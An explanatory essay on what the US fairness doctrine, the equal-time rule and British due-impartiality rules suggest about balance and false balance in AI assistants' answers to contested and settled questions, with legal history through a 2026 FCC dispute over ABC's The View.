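# Lessons from broadcast balance rules for viewpoint diversity in AI answers

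## What balance means and how it can mislead

In journalism and broadcasting, balance means giving opposing views a fair hearing. It became a norm in British and American newsrooms in the first half of the twentieth century, when reporting was becoming a profession and reporters wanted to show that they took no side. Governments then wrote versions of it into the rules for radio and television. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now face much the same problem in deciding how their assistants should answer questions on which people disagree.

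Three broadcast rules matter most here. The fairness doctrine, a policy of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 1949 to 1987, required broadcasters to cover controversial issues of interest to their communities and to provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views (FCC, 1986). The equal-time rule, a separate US law that people often confuse with the doctrine, requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate for office to offer equal opportunities to that candidate's opponents. Due impartiality, the British standard, requires broadcasters to treat views in a way that suits the subject, which need not mean treating them equally.

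Balance need not mean equal space, and regulators have had to repeat the point. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, defines the "due" in "due impartiality" as adequate or appropriate to the programme's subject and nature, and states in its guidance that this does not require giving every view equal time. In a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom also wrote that due impartiality is not "a mathematical construct" and does not mean "neutral".

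A fair hearing needs some measure other than time. Wikipedia's editors ask whether the major participants in a dispute could agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, adapts this test for AI answers. People on each side need only recognise their own position in the answer, even if they dislike the answer as a whole.

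### Contested, settled and mixed questions

How much attention a view deserves depends on the question. A contested question is one on which informed people reasonably disagree, because the evidence is open or because their values differ. One example is whether there should be a carbon tax, which is a charge on fuels or emissions based on how much carbon dioxide is released. Two people can accept the same forecast of how far the tax would cut emissions and still disagree about whether the cut is worth higher heating bills, or whether governments should steer what people buy.

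A settled question is a factual question on which the evidence and the relevant experts strongly support one answer. One example is whether humans are warming the climate. They are, mostly by burning fossil fuels, and climate scientists agree on this almost unanimously.

Many of the questions people ask are mixed, meaning they combine settled facts with contested facts or values. "Do we need a carbon tax to stop humans warming the climate?" correctly assumes that humans are causing the warming, but no measurement of the atmosphere can decide whether we need the tax. Even the plain question of whether to have a carbon tax becomes mixed when someone opposes the tax because they believe the warming is natural. Their position on the tax is legitimate, but their belief about the climate is mistaken. A fair answer has to present the position without supporting the belief.

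Health reporters work with a similar line. Under the definition of false balance in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, they can include as many perspectives as possible on matters of opinion, which science cannot show to be true or untrue. They can also include a perspective that has some scientific evidence behind it, even if other evidence points elsewhere. This no longer applies when the consensus from the evidence is strong enough for people to regard something as a fact. Deciding when a question has reached that point is harder than stating the definition, and people who want the question to stay open will dispute the decision.

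### Two opposite errors

False balance, or false equivalence, means presenting views as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one of them. In summer 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on "Is climate change real?". The station invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue against Philip Foster, who rejected the scientific consensus and campaigned for the repeal of Britain's Climate Change Act. Read refused to go on air and wrote in the Guardian that the matter was as settled as whether smoking causes cancer. The station found another guest and went ahead.

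A listener to such a programme who has no training in climate science cannot weigh the measurements herself, so she sensibly looks at who disagrees with whom. She takes the BBC's invitation as a sign that each guest is worth hearing and the debate as a sign that the experts are divided, so she suspends judgement. Every step would be reasonable if the producers had picked an open question, and she has no easy way of knowing that they had not. Philosophers call such clues higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the state of the evidence. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that it is unusually hard to rebut. A guest can lose every exchange and still keep the credibility that comes from having a reputable platform. Experiments have linked falsely balanced reports to mistaken beliefs about what scientists think.

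The two-guest format would have served listeners reasonably well if the producers had asked which climate measures governments should put first, so the format itself was not the mistake.

An answer can mention a view that the evidence has refuted without committing false balance. An assistant asked whether humans are warming the climate can explain why some people credit the sun instead, and what measurements of the sun's output show. It would be false balance to present the two explanations as comparably credible. Stray considers an extreme case, the shape of the Earth. He thinks it would be tiresome for an assistant to hedge such a well-supported fact every time it came up. But if the user is a flat-earther, he would include the best arguments for a flat Earth, partly out of respect and partly in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. That seems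 right as long as the answer also makes clear which arguments succeed, because a flat-earther is the user most likely to be misled by false balance on this question.

False balance also occurs in political reporting when a dispute includes a claim that could be checked. During the 2019 British election campaign, the BBC's main evening television news reported the Conservative claim to be building 40 new hospitals and the Labour leader's rebuttal, without saying whether the claim was true. The BBC's own fact-checking service had concluded that 40 new hospitals were not being built, but only people who read its work online learned this. Reporters have practical reasons for quoting both sides without checking who is right. Deadlines are short, checking takes expertise, and quoting both sides protects reporters from accusations of bias.

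A balance rule can itself cause this error. Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy at Duke University, argued in CJR's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020) that the doctrine allowed tobacco companies to counter news of research linking cigarettes to cancer with the false claim that there was no meaningful link. On this account, the problem starts with applying the duty of balance to "controversial" issues. A question can remain publicly controversial long after the evidence has settled it, and a company with enough money can keep the argument going.

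The opposite of false balance is one-sidedness, which makes a contested question look settled. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether there should be a carbon tax, and the assistant replies that there should, because the tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do and leaves firms free to find the cheapest way of cutting emissions. The user hears nothing about the burden on poorer households, or about factories that might move to countries without a tax. Every sentence in the answer may be defensible, so checking it for accuracy would not expose the problem. Stray lists many ways to mislead with true statements, including leaving out key facts, cherry-picking examples and treating some facts as important and others as not.

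A rule of equal space fixes only one of these. If an answer gives two paragraphs to each side of the carbon tax debate, the reader learns roughly what the disagreement is about, though the split leaves no obvious place for someone who wants to cut emissions by regulation instead. If an answer divides its space the same way on whether humans are causing global warming, the reader gets two paragraphs of well-tested science beside two paragraphs of claims that scientists have examined and rejected, and the equal space makes them look equally well supported.

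Giving views space in proportion to the evidence, rather than equal space, fixes the climate answer but makes the carbon tax answer worse. Evidence can help predict what a carbon tax would do to emissions, prices and jobs, but it can't settle how much a coal town's livelihood should count against a cooler climate later in the century, so it can't determine how much space each side of that question should get. An assistant that divided the space by, say, how many economists favour the tax would be presenting a value judgement as a finding. Any workable rule must therefore require the assistant to identify first whether the user is asking about facts or values, and to do this for each part of a question that mixes them.

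### A station and an assistant

The case for drawing lessons from broadcasting rests mainly on reach. According to CJR, the fairness doctrine reflected policymakers' concern about a medium that could influence more people, and more immediately, than any other at the time. AI assistants have reached that scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports over a billion monthly users for the Gemini app, and its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports the same for AI Mode, which answers queries inside Google's search engine. Many people use more than one of these products, so the figures can't be added together, but it is safe to say that well over a billion people use at least one.

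There is also some evidence that language models influence people's political views. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. The conversations made people of every political orientation more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but they had told them to include their "own subjective thoughts". The result therefore applies to models that volunteer opinions and is weaker evidence about models meant to be balanced. Stray adds that such a shift does not prove bias, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Bias depends on whether the model left out information or perspectives.

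Producers and AI assistants also do similar jobs. Both select from more material than anyone could present, and the audience sees only what they select. They differ in other respects, and those differences affect which parts of the broadcast rules are worth borrowing.

Stations chose their own topics, so the fairness doctrine required them to cover controversial issues as well as air contrasting views. Otherwise, a station could have complied by staying silent. With an AI assistant, the user chooses the topic, and the closest the assistant can come to silence is a refusal or an answer too vague to be informative. The temptation to give one is probably strongest on the subjects that the doctrine was meant to get on air. The user also chooses the wording. Producers at BBC Radio Cambridgeshire could have replaced "Is climate change real?" with a better question, but an assistant has to respond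 to the question it gets, even if it contains a false premise.

A station also broadcast the same programme to everyone, so rivals, campaigners and regulators could all hear it, and anyone who thought it unfair could point to it. Napoli observed that each person's social media feed is in effect a separate newscast, which makes a fairness rule far harder to apply. Private conversations with an AI assistant vary even more, because the text itself may be new each time. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar that asked models which country Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory long disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan, belongs to. The models' answer depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Neither group of users would have had any reason to suspect this. Finding such differences requires asking the same question many times, in different words and languages, and comparing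 the answers.

Broadcasters could spread balance over a schedule. Ofcom's code has let them achieve due impartiality "over a series of programmes taken as a whole", provided that the programmes have an editorial link, deal with the same or related issues and go out within an appropriate period to a similar audience. On matters of major controversy the code has been stricter, calling for a wide range of significant views in each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. An assistant has no such schedule, so if it gives one person the case for a carbon tax and another the case against, its answers balance on average but neither person gets a balanced answer. Worse, an assistant that told environmentalists to support the tax and conservatives to oppose it would look even in the aggregate, although it would be telling each group what it wanted to hear.

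Broadcasting and AI answers differ in degree. Many listeners heard one programme in a series and missed the rest, and AI users, unlike radio listeners, can ask a follow-up question if they doubt an answer. But follow-up questions help only people who already suspect that something is missing. Everyone else may see only one answer, so that answer has to include whatever balance the question requires.

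The last difference is legal. American broadcasters were licensed to use a limited number of frequencies, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Fairness Doctrine* traces the policy to the belief that this scarcity compelled the government to stop stations from advocating a single perspective. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for broadcasters but rejected a similar duty for newspapers. AI assistants do not use scarce frequencies. Napoli has suggested, for social media, that the law might treat users' pooled data as a public resource, much as it treats the airwaves, and attach duties to its use. He conceded that this would require completely rethinking property rights in data, and expected that without such a change any federal fairness mandate for the platforms would fail as the attempt to bind newspapers did.

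## The US fairness doctrine, 1949 to 1987

The fairness doctrine relaxed a stricter rule. In its Mayflower decision of 1941, the FCC told broadcasters that they could not be advocates. The Mayflower company had applied for the licence of a rival station, WAAB in Boston, which had been broadcasting editorials about candidates and public disputes. WAAB kept its licence only by promising to stop. According to *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020), the FCC realised by the end of the decade that station owners were avoiding opinion altogether so that nobody could accuse them of advocacy. In 1949 the FCC let stations air their own views, provided they aired other people's as well.

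### Two duties

The FCC enforced the first duty, to cover controversial issues, far less than the second, to give contrasting views on them a reasonable opportunity to be heard. It presumed that stations were meeting the first duty and declined to pick topics for them. By 1985 it had upheld only one complaint of neglect, which Representative Patsy Mink and others had brought over a West Virginia radio station's failure to cover strip mining. Almost all its orders to stations concerned the second duty. Even when an issue was too minor for the FCC to require coverage, a station that covered it could owe time to the other side. A station could avoid that obligation, at almost no risk, by ignoring a local dispute. The FCC's own *Fairness Report* (1985) argued that this encouraged stations to air as little controversy as the first duty allowed.

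Two later rules made the second duty more demanding. In 1963, after a dispute involving a station in Cullman, Alabama, the FCC ruled that a station that had sold time to one side of an issue could not refuse time to the other side because it was unable to pay. The rule applied only if the station had no other plans to cover the opposing view and could not find a sponsor for it.

The personal-attack rule, which the FCC codified in 1967, applied when someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identifiable person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue. The station then had to notify the target within a week, supply a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer the target a reasonable opportunity to reply on air. The general doctrine, by contrast, let the station choose who spoke.

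### From complaint to remedy

A viewer who thought a station unfair had to complain to the station first, and some disputes ended there. If the station's answer did not satisfy her, she could go to the FCC, but the FCC would not take the matter up with the station until she had made a prima facie case, meaning specific evidence that would establish a violation if nobody rebutted it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the requirements in *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). She had to name the station, the particular controversial issue, and the date and time of the programme. She also had to give her grounds for saying that the station had presented only one side, and say whether it had offered, or planned to offer, time for other views.

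Complainants found it hard to establish grounds because the FCC judged a station on its overall programming. A one-sided documentary broke no rule if the other side had appeared in the station's news bulletins, so the complainant had to show that the other side was missing from hundreds of hours of broadcasts. In 1974 the FCC eased this burden by saying it would normally accept a joint statement from several regular viewers that they had not come across the missing view. Regular viewers were those who routinely watched the evening news and a significant part of the station's public affairs programmes.

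The FCC asked stations to respond to only a small share of complaints, 94 of about 2,400 in the 1973 fiscal year. When a station did respond, the FCC considered whether it had chosen its issues, speakers, formats and times reasonably and in good faith, not whether the FCC would have made the same choices. If the station had not met that standard, the FCC usually ordered it to broadcast more of the neglected side.

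The FCC could go beyond that mild remedy and refuse to renew a station's licence. In 1970 it did this on fairness grounds to WXUR, an evangelical station near Philadelphia that broadcast a lot of controversial material. WXUR had let opponents on the air, but the FCC objected that its hosts were antagonistic towards them. The appeals court upheld the decision on other grounds.

The fairness doctrine did not require broadcasters to give each side equal time. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit case, called the standard "a rough and not mathematical balance" over a period of time. Equal treatment is workable for election candidates, whom Congress covered with a separate rule, because the ballot determines who gets a share. To require equal time in an argument about nuclear power, a regulator would first have had to decide how many sides there were.

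The FCC preferred to let stations decide which viewpoints to cover, but it still had to review their choices. Stations had to cover only "major" or "significant" viewpoints, and the FCC checked whether they had identified these reasonably. Justice William Brennan objected in 1973 that such a rule favours already established views. The standard was also so loose that no station could be sure in advance how much coverage was enough.

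### Red Lion and the scarcity argument

The Supreme Court ruled on the doctrine in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) describes how the dispute began. In November 1964 WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a programme in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis spent about two minutes attacking the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate that year. When Cook asked for free airtime to reply, the station's owner offered to sell him fifteen minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time for free, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by eight votes to none.

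More people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to license some and exclude the rest. The Court reasoned that a licensee therefore had no right to keep the frequency for his own opinions, and that the government could require him to act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for the people it had shut out. In the Court's view, the rights of viewers and listeners mattered most.

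The weak step in this argument is from licensing to content. If frequencies are limited, someone must allocate them, but it doesn't follow that the allocator may also supervise what licence-holders broadcast. The FCC made this point itself in 1985. Hazlett and Sosa call the Court's view of scarcity dubious and cite the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1959 that almost all resources are scarce and that prices can ration them. Newsprint, for example, is scarce, yet nobody licenses newspapers. Defenders of the doctrine answered that would-be broadcasters still outnumbered the available frequencies. That was true, but it supports licensing more directly than a duty of balance.

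Broadcasters had warned that they would drop controversial subjects if they owed free time to critics. This is known as a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech for fear of penalties or complaints. Relying on the FCC's assurance, the Court called the danger speculative, but it promised to reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine was reducing "the volume and quality of coverage". Much of the later argument over the doctrine was therefore about evidence of this effect.

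### Cigarettes

The second duty applied to "issues", and in *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968) the appeals court considered whether an advertisement could take a side on an issue without mentioning it. John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, had asked WCBS-TV in New York for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The commercials showed attractive people enjoying a smoke and made no argument about health. The FCC agreed that they presented one side of a controversial issue, whether smoking is desirable. It told stations that carried them to give significant time to the case against smoking, but rejected Banzhaf's claim to roughly equal time. The court upheld the ruling, relying heavily on the danger to public health and treating cigarettes as a special case.

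In *Banzhaf*, the doctrine's duty to air contrasting views brought the medical evidence on smoking to the same audience that cigarette makers had reached by buying large amounts of airtime. But the doctrine did not require the views aired to be accurate, so it improved what viewers knew only when the missing side happened to be right.

The special case for cigarette commercials was hard to limit to cigarettes. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued, roughly, that if a cigarette commercial takes a side on smoking, a car commercial takes one on air pollution. Hazlett and Sosa also mention complaints about advertisements for snowmobiles, trash compactors and Crest toothpaste. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to advertisements unless they openly discussed public issues.

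### Counting sentences at CBS

The 1979 case raised a different problem with the word "issue". The American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that thought television news was too dovish, set out to prove it by measurement. Its researchers transcribed the *CBS Evening News* broadcasts of 1972 and picked out 1,396 items on Vietnam or on American, Soviet or Chinese military and foreign policy. They discarded plain reports of events, which left 274 items containing explicit opinions, and sorted the sentences in those items into three viewpoints. Viewpoint A was that the threat to national security was greater than the government thought, or that the country should do more about it. Viewpoint B was that the government's position was about right, and viewpoint C was that the threat was smaller or that the country should do less. Viewpoint A accounted for 3.54% of the sentences, B for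 34.63% and C for 61.83%. Even without the references to Vietnam, C outnumbered A by three to one.

The foundation asked the FCC to make CBS give viewpoint A a reasonable opportunity. The FCC dismissed the complaint without requiring an answer from CBS, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal six to three. The majority found that the foundation had not identified an issue, because it had grouped an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, amnesty for draft evaders, relations with China and the Vietnam war under national security. The judges held that several topics make up one issue only if an average viewer would take a view on one as supporting or contradicting a view on another. Someone who hears a politician call for an amnesty learns almost nothing about the arms treaty, so combining coverage of the two cannot show whether coverage of either was balanced.

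Chief Judge Skelly Wright, who agreed with the result, criticized the study's scale. The foundation had put the government's position in the middle, as though fair coverage would depart from it equally in both directions. But 1972 was an election year, and President Nixon's administration represented viewpoint B while his opponent, George McGovern, represented viewpoint C. If CBS had divided its time evenly between the two campaigns, viewpoint A would have almost disappeared and the study would have reported bias. Wright also doubted the coding. The researchers had filed a restaurant owner's remarks about the songs and dances of Chinese schoolchildren under Chinese military and foreign policy.

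The dissenters thought it was "plain as day" that the issue was whether the country should do more, less or the same about threats to its security. Journalists had understood this without difficulty in some thirty newspaper and magazine articles about the study. The complaint also contained separate evidence on narrower topics, such as military spending, which the FCC had not considered. The dissenters argued that if the FCC could dismiss a complaint this thorough, nobody could use the doctrine to hold a broadcaster to account on any really large issue.

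The dissenters were persuasive about the narrower topics, which the FCC could have examined one at a time. They had no good answer to Wright's point about the middle of the scale, and the headline percentages depend on it. Wright believed such a study could succeed if it took one precise issue, included only material clearly about it, and sorted views against something fixed, such as whether a speaker wanted the defence budget to rise, fall or stay the same. That would make the sorting more objective but wouldn't settle what share of the coverage each view deserved. Anyone who codes a large set of AI answers for political slant has to make the same choices.

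### Complaints as a campaign tool

Fred Cook's demand for reply time was part of a party operation as well as one man's answer to an attack, which is how the Supreme Court treated it. Hazlett and Sosa recount the operation from Friendly's *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975). In 1963 the Kennedy administration and its allies organised a committee to support a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The committee demanded free reply time whenever a conservative broadcaster denounced the treaty.

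For the 1964 election, the Democratic National Committee paid for a professional operation to monitor right-wing radio and handed out kits explaining how to claim airtime. The committee ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book to make sure it was published, and its monitors told Cook about Hargis's broadcast. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

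Accounts of the scale differ. Hazlett and Sosa report that 1,035 letters to stations produced 1,678 hours of free time, while Samples and Matzko report about 1,700 free broadcasts. The figure seems more likely to count broadcasts than hours, since 1,678 hours would average more than an hour and a half per letter, and Hargis's own slot lasted fifteen minutes.

The campaign could work without the FCC ruling against many stations. A letter cost the sender almost nothing, but a small station that sold Hargis a quarter of an hour for $7.50 and then gave away another quarter of an hour made nothing on the exchange, even before paying anyone to deal with the letter. Martin Firestone, a Washington lawyer who had worked at the FCC, told the Democrats in a confidential report that many stations would start dropping the programmes if they kept up the campaign all year. Most of the stations that carried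 Hargis did drop him. Samples and Matzko, who oppose this kind of regulation, believe the wider effort, which included targeted tax audits, pressed hundreds of stations into abandoning conservative programmes.

Republicans used the doctrine too. After President Nixon made five televised speeches on Vietnam policy, CBS gave the Democrats time to respond. The Republican National Committee complained that the Democrats had strayed onto other subjects and demanded time to reply. The FCC agreed, but the appeals court overturned its decision. The dispute showed that the second duty did not specify when an exchange was over. In private, Nixon's aide Charles Colson telephoned the head of CBS about once a month to press for better coverage.

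The doctrine is now known mainly for these episodes. Magarian (2008), in *Substantive Media Regulation*, observed that few people had spoken well of it in the previous two decades. But in the 1980s it had defenders across the political spectrum. When the FCC reviewed the doctrine, the National Rifle Association, Mobil, and civil-liberties and civil-rights groups asked the agency to keep it. The second duty gave organisations without their own station one of their few ways onto the air.

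The Public Media Center, which helped groups claim airtime, described how an anti-nuclear group answered an industry advertising campaign before a public vote. The group filed a complaint against the largest station on a Thursday night and withdrew it the next day after a settlement. By Friday evening, every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the group's for free. The Center considered this a success, but the FCC cited it as evidence of abuse because some of the stations had said that their news coverage already provided balance.

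The United Church of Christ, which had opposed the licence of a Mississippi station that promoted segregation, made the bluntest defence of the doctrine. It told the FCC that the doctrine had served its purpose if it had moderated right-wing broadcasters of that era. The FCC replied that using the doctrine to suppress any point of view, however abhorrent, defeated its purpose. Both positions make sense, because a complaint could either widen or narrow the range of views a station aired. The range widened when a segregationist station put black speakers on the air, and narrowed when a station dropped a right-wing broadcaster such as Hargis to avoid trouble.

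### The FCC turns against the doctrine

In 1984 the Supreme Court said again that it would reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced speech. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, had already co-written an article calling for a market approach to broadcasting. The FCC took comments from more than a hundred parties and concluded in 1985 that the doctrine deterred the coverage it was supposed to encourage.

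Broadcasters could spend a lot of time and money defending themselves against fairness complaints. One complaint accused KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, of one-sided coverage of a bond issue for an international exposition. The FCC took 20 months to clear the station, which spent at least $20,000 on legal fees and about 480 hours of managers' and journalists' time on the case. The legal fees equalled about an eighth of what the average Spokane television station earned in a year. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on private pensions.

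The FCC also collected accounts of programmes that stations had abandoned. A manager in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults, and a Pennsylvania station dropped one on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith, both because they feared the cost of complaints. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, submitted 45 such examples.

Supporters of the doctrine objected that these statements were self-serving, since the industry wanted the rule repealed, and that 45 examples proved little about thousands of stations. They also pointed out that the FCC forwarded only a small fraction of complaints, and that some of the broadcasters had misread the rules. The FCC was right to dismiss the last point, since a manager who wrongly expects a complaint may still cancel the programme. Its answer on self-interest was weaker. It argued that journalists who admit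 to timidity damage their own reputations, but these admissions came in a proceeding where they could help win repeal.

Some of the best evidence that the doctrine chilled speech came from the Public Media Center, which supported the doctrine and described how to use it to keep an opponent off the air. During a California campaign for a deposit on bottles, the Center's allies wrote to all 500 of the state's stations, demanding free time and suggesting that they could avoid having to give it by selling no advertisements to the industry. Fewer than a third of the stations sold any. Nobody knows how many would have sold them without the letter, and a station could refuse the advertisements and still cover the vote in its news.

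In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court asked about the doctrine's net effect, so the FCC had to compare the programmes that stations cancelled with the replies that they aired only because the doctrine required them. The FCC's report gives many examples of both but no estimate of either total, and the FCC did not calculate the difference.

### Repeal and the Syracuse litigation

The FCC left the doctrine in force in 1985, partly because it was unsure whether Congress had made the doctrine law in 1959. A case already under way gave the commission a chance to act. The Syracuse Peace Council, an anti-nuclear group, had complained that a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements promoting a nuclear power plant as a sound investment and gave too little time to the other side. The FCC found a violation in December 1984. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine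 was unconstitutional.

In 1986 the appeals court held, in a separate case, that Congress had not written the doctrine into law. In January 1987 it told the FCC that it had to answer Meredith's constitutional argument. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine a statute, but President Reagan vetoed it. On August 4, 1987, the FCC used the Syracuse case to abolish the doctrine, finding it both unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest. The appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989 only on the public-interest ground, so *Red Lion* remained the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the constitutional question. The personal-attack rule survived until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to drop it.

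### What happened on the radio

Repeal allowed researchers to compare broadcasting with and without the doctrine. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, treated the prospect of giving away reply time as a deterrent to airing controversial speech. If they were right, stations should have aired more of it after repeal.

In a 1998 article, Hazlett and Sosa used an industry yearbook that listed the main formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995, counting any format that filled more than 20 hours a week. They grouped the formats into music, information, religious, foreign-language and mixed, with news, talk and public affairs counted as information. On AM radio, information rose from 4.29% of formats in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995, and almost 21 percentage points of that rise came after 1987. On FM it rose only from 4.64% to 7.39%. Their statistical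 analysis found a significant change in AM formats after the repeal, and little effect from a 1981 deregulation that ended guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming stations should carry.

The timing fits their theory, and the AM increase is too large to be a quirk of the data. But the doctrine ended everywhere at once, so no stations remained under it for comparison, and AM radio was changing for other reasons. FM sounds better and had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, so AM stations had good reason to give up music regardless of what the FCC did. Music's share of AM formats fell by 39 percentage points between 1975 and 1995, while information's share rose by 23. The remaining 16 points went to religious, foreign-language and mixed formats, and the theory that the doctrine discouraged political controversy does not obviously explain their growth.

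Another difficulty is that the doctrine had also applied to FM stations, whose formats changed much less. Hazlett and Sosa suggest that repeal let AM stations exploit their existing advantage in talk, which doesn't need high-quality sound. That is plausible, but it makes repeal one cause among several. Another is Rush Limbaugh's national programme, which began in 1988 and gave struggling stations a success to copy, though it is hard to tell how much of that success depended on repeal. In a working paper, Pienkny tries a better design, comparing local markets by how much room each had for talk radio to grow.

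Hazlett and Sosa also describe the second duty as "equal access", which overstates it, since stations only had to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard and could often do so through their own news. More important, a format label identifies the kind of programme a station broadcast but not the views in it. If a station replaced music with three hours of one host's opinions, the change counts as an increase in information, whether or not anyone on the programme disagreed with him. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that stations broadcast more talk after 1987, but they don't measure whether listeners heard more contrasting views, which the second duty was meant to secure.

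## The equal-time rule for political candidates

The equal-time rule outlived the fairness doctrine because it is an act of Congress, which the FCC cannot repeal. It dates from the Radio Act of 1927 and is now section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. It covers far less than the doctrine did, applying only when a candidate for public office appears on a broadcast station. It does not apply to cable channels, podcasts or streaming services.

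### From an appearance to an offer

If a station lets a legally qualified candidate use its airwaves, it must offer equal opportunities to every other legally qualified candidate for the same office, and it may not censor what any of them says. A candidate is legally qualified, roughly, if she has publicly announced that she is running and meets the legal requirements for holding the office (FCC, 2026).

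A station must record any free time it gives a candidate in its political file, which is online and open to the public. It does not have to seek out the candidate's opponents, but they can then ask for their share. They are entitled to comparable time and placement, meaning the same amount of free time in a slot that normally draws a similar audience.

Suppose a station gives one of three candidates for a Senate seat ten minutes on a Friday-night variety show. The other two ask for time. The station gives the second candidate ten minutes on the next Friday's show but offers the third a ten-minute slot at four in the morning. Anyone with the list of candidates, the political file and the programme schedule can see that the station has broken the rule. They don't have to decide what the issue was or sort sentences into viewpoints, as the study of CBS's national-security coverage did.

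Compliance with the equal-time rule can be quick to check. Days before the 2024 presidential election, Kamala Harris appeared on NBC's comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, and Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, accused the network of evading the rule. But NBC offered Donald Trump equal time, so there was no violation, as Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule*.

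The equal-time rule counts minutes, which misses most of what can make coverage unfair. Ten minutes of friendly chat counts the same as ten minutes of hostile questioning. A host can attack a candidate every morning without the station having to offer anyone equal time, as long as no rival candidate appears on the programme. An hour on immigration with no candidate on air does not trigger the rule either, and the fairness doctrine has not covered such programmes since 1987.

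The rule also applies to appearances that have nothing to do with a campaign. From the late 1960s through the 1980s, many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films because his opponents could have demanded free time in return, according to Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*.

### Who decides what is news

In 1959 the FCC began applying the rule to candidates who appeared in newscasts. Congress responded that year by exempting genuine ("bona fide") newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and on-the-spot coverage of news events such as party conventions.

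Most later arguments have been about interviews. The FCC asks whether the programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose guests, content and format for newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate. The FCC can usually answer the first two questions from a schedule and a contract. The third is about motive, so it requires the kind of judgement that the rest of the rule avoids.

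The FCC at first read the exemption narrowly, and in 1960 refused to apply it to Jack Paar's late-night show. In a 1984 case about the talk show *Donahue*, it relaxed its approach and said it would ask only whether a station's claim of newsworthiness was reasonable. ABC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists the programmes that qualified afterwards, including *The Jerry Springer Show*, Howard Stern's radio show, the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* and, in 2006, call-in programmes hosted by a sitting governor and a sitting senator. *The View*, a daytime ABC programme in which a panel of women discuss the news and interview guests, qualified in 2002. In 2003 the FCC told stations that they could rely on the exemption without asking for a ruling.

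By 2025, the rule as written was as strict as ever, but it hardly affected talk shows. That September Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, acknowledged that past decisions suggested most late-night shows were bona fide news programmes, and said ABC could probably argue the same for *The View* (quoted in TV Insider, *‘The View,’ Other Late-Night Shows to Be Affected by FCC’s New Guidance*).

### The dispute over *The View*

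On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff division, issued its notice on talk shows. The Bureau said that each exemption covered only the programme for which it was requested, as that programme stood at the time. It also said that nobody had given the FCC evidence that any talk show then on television would qualify. It encouraged stations that wanted certainty to petition for a ruling.

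Twelve days later *The View* interviewed James Talarico, a Democrat running in the Texas primary for the US Senate. On February 11 the bureau asked KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, whether it had recorded the appearance in its political file. KTRK replied the next day that it had not, because the programme was exempt. In March the bureau answered that 19 other Texas stations carrying ABC's programmes had recorded the interview, and ordered KTRK to petition for a ruling. ABC says those stations did so more than two weeks after the broadcast, apparently because the FCC had asked them to.

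On April 28 the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply early to renew their licences. The licences had between two and a half and just over five years left to run, according to a table in the complaint that ABC (2026) later filed in court. The FCC's stated reason was an investigation into whether the diversity practices of Disney, ABC's parent company, amounted to unlawful discrimination, so the licence review was formally unrelated to equal time.

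ABC filed its petition on May 7, under protest. Later that month the FCC (2026) asked the public whether *The View* qualified as news and whether the equal-time law was constitutional. Noveck (2026) reported in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* that more than 77,000 comments had arrived by July, and that ABC said an "undeniable majority" supported the programme. ABC had enlisted its audience in the campaign, so the total is poor evidence of what the wider public thought.

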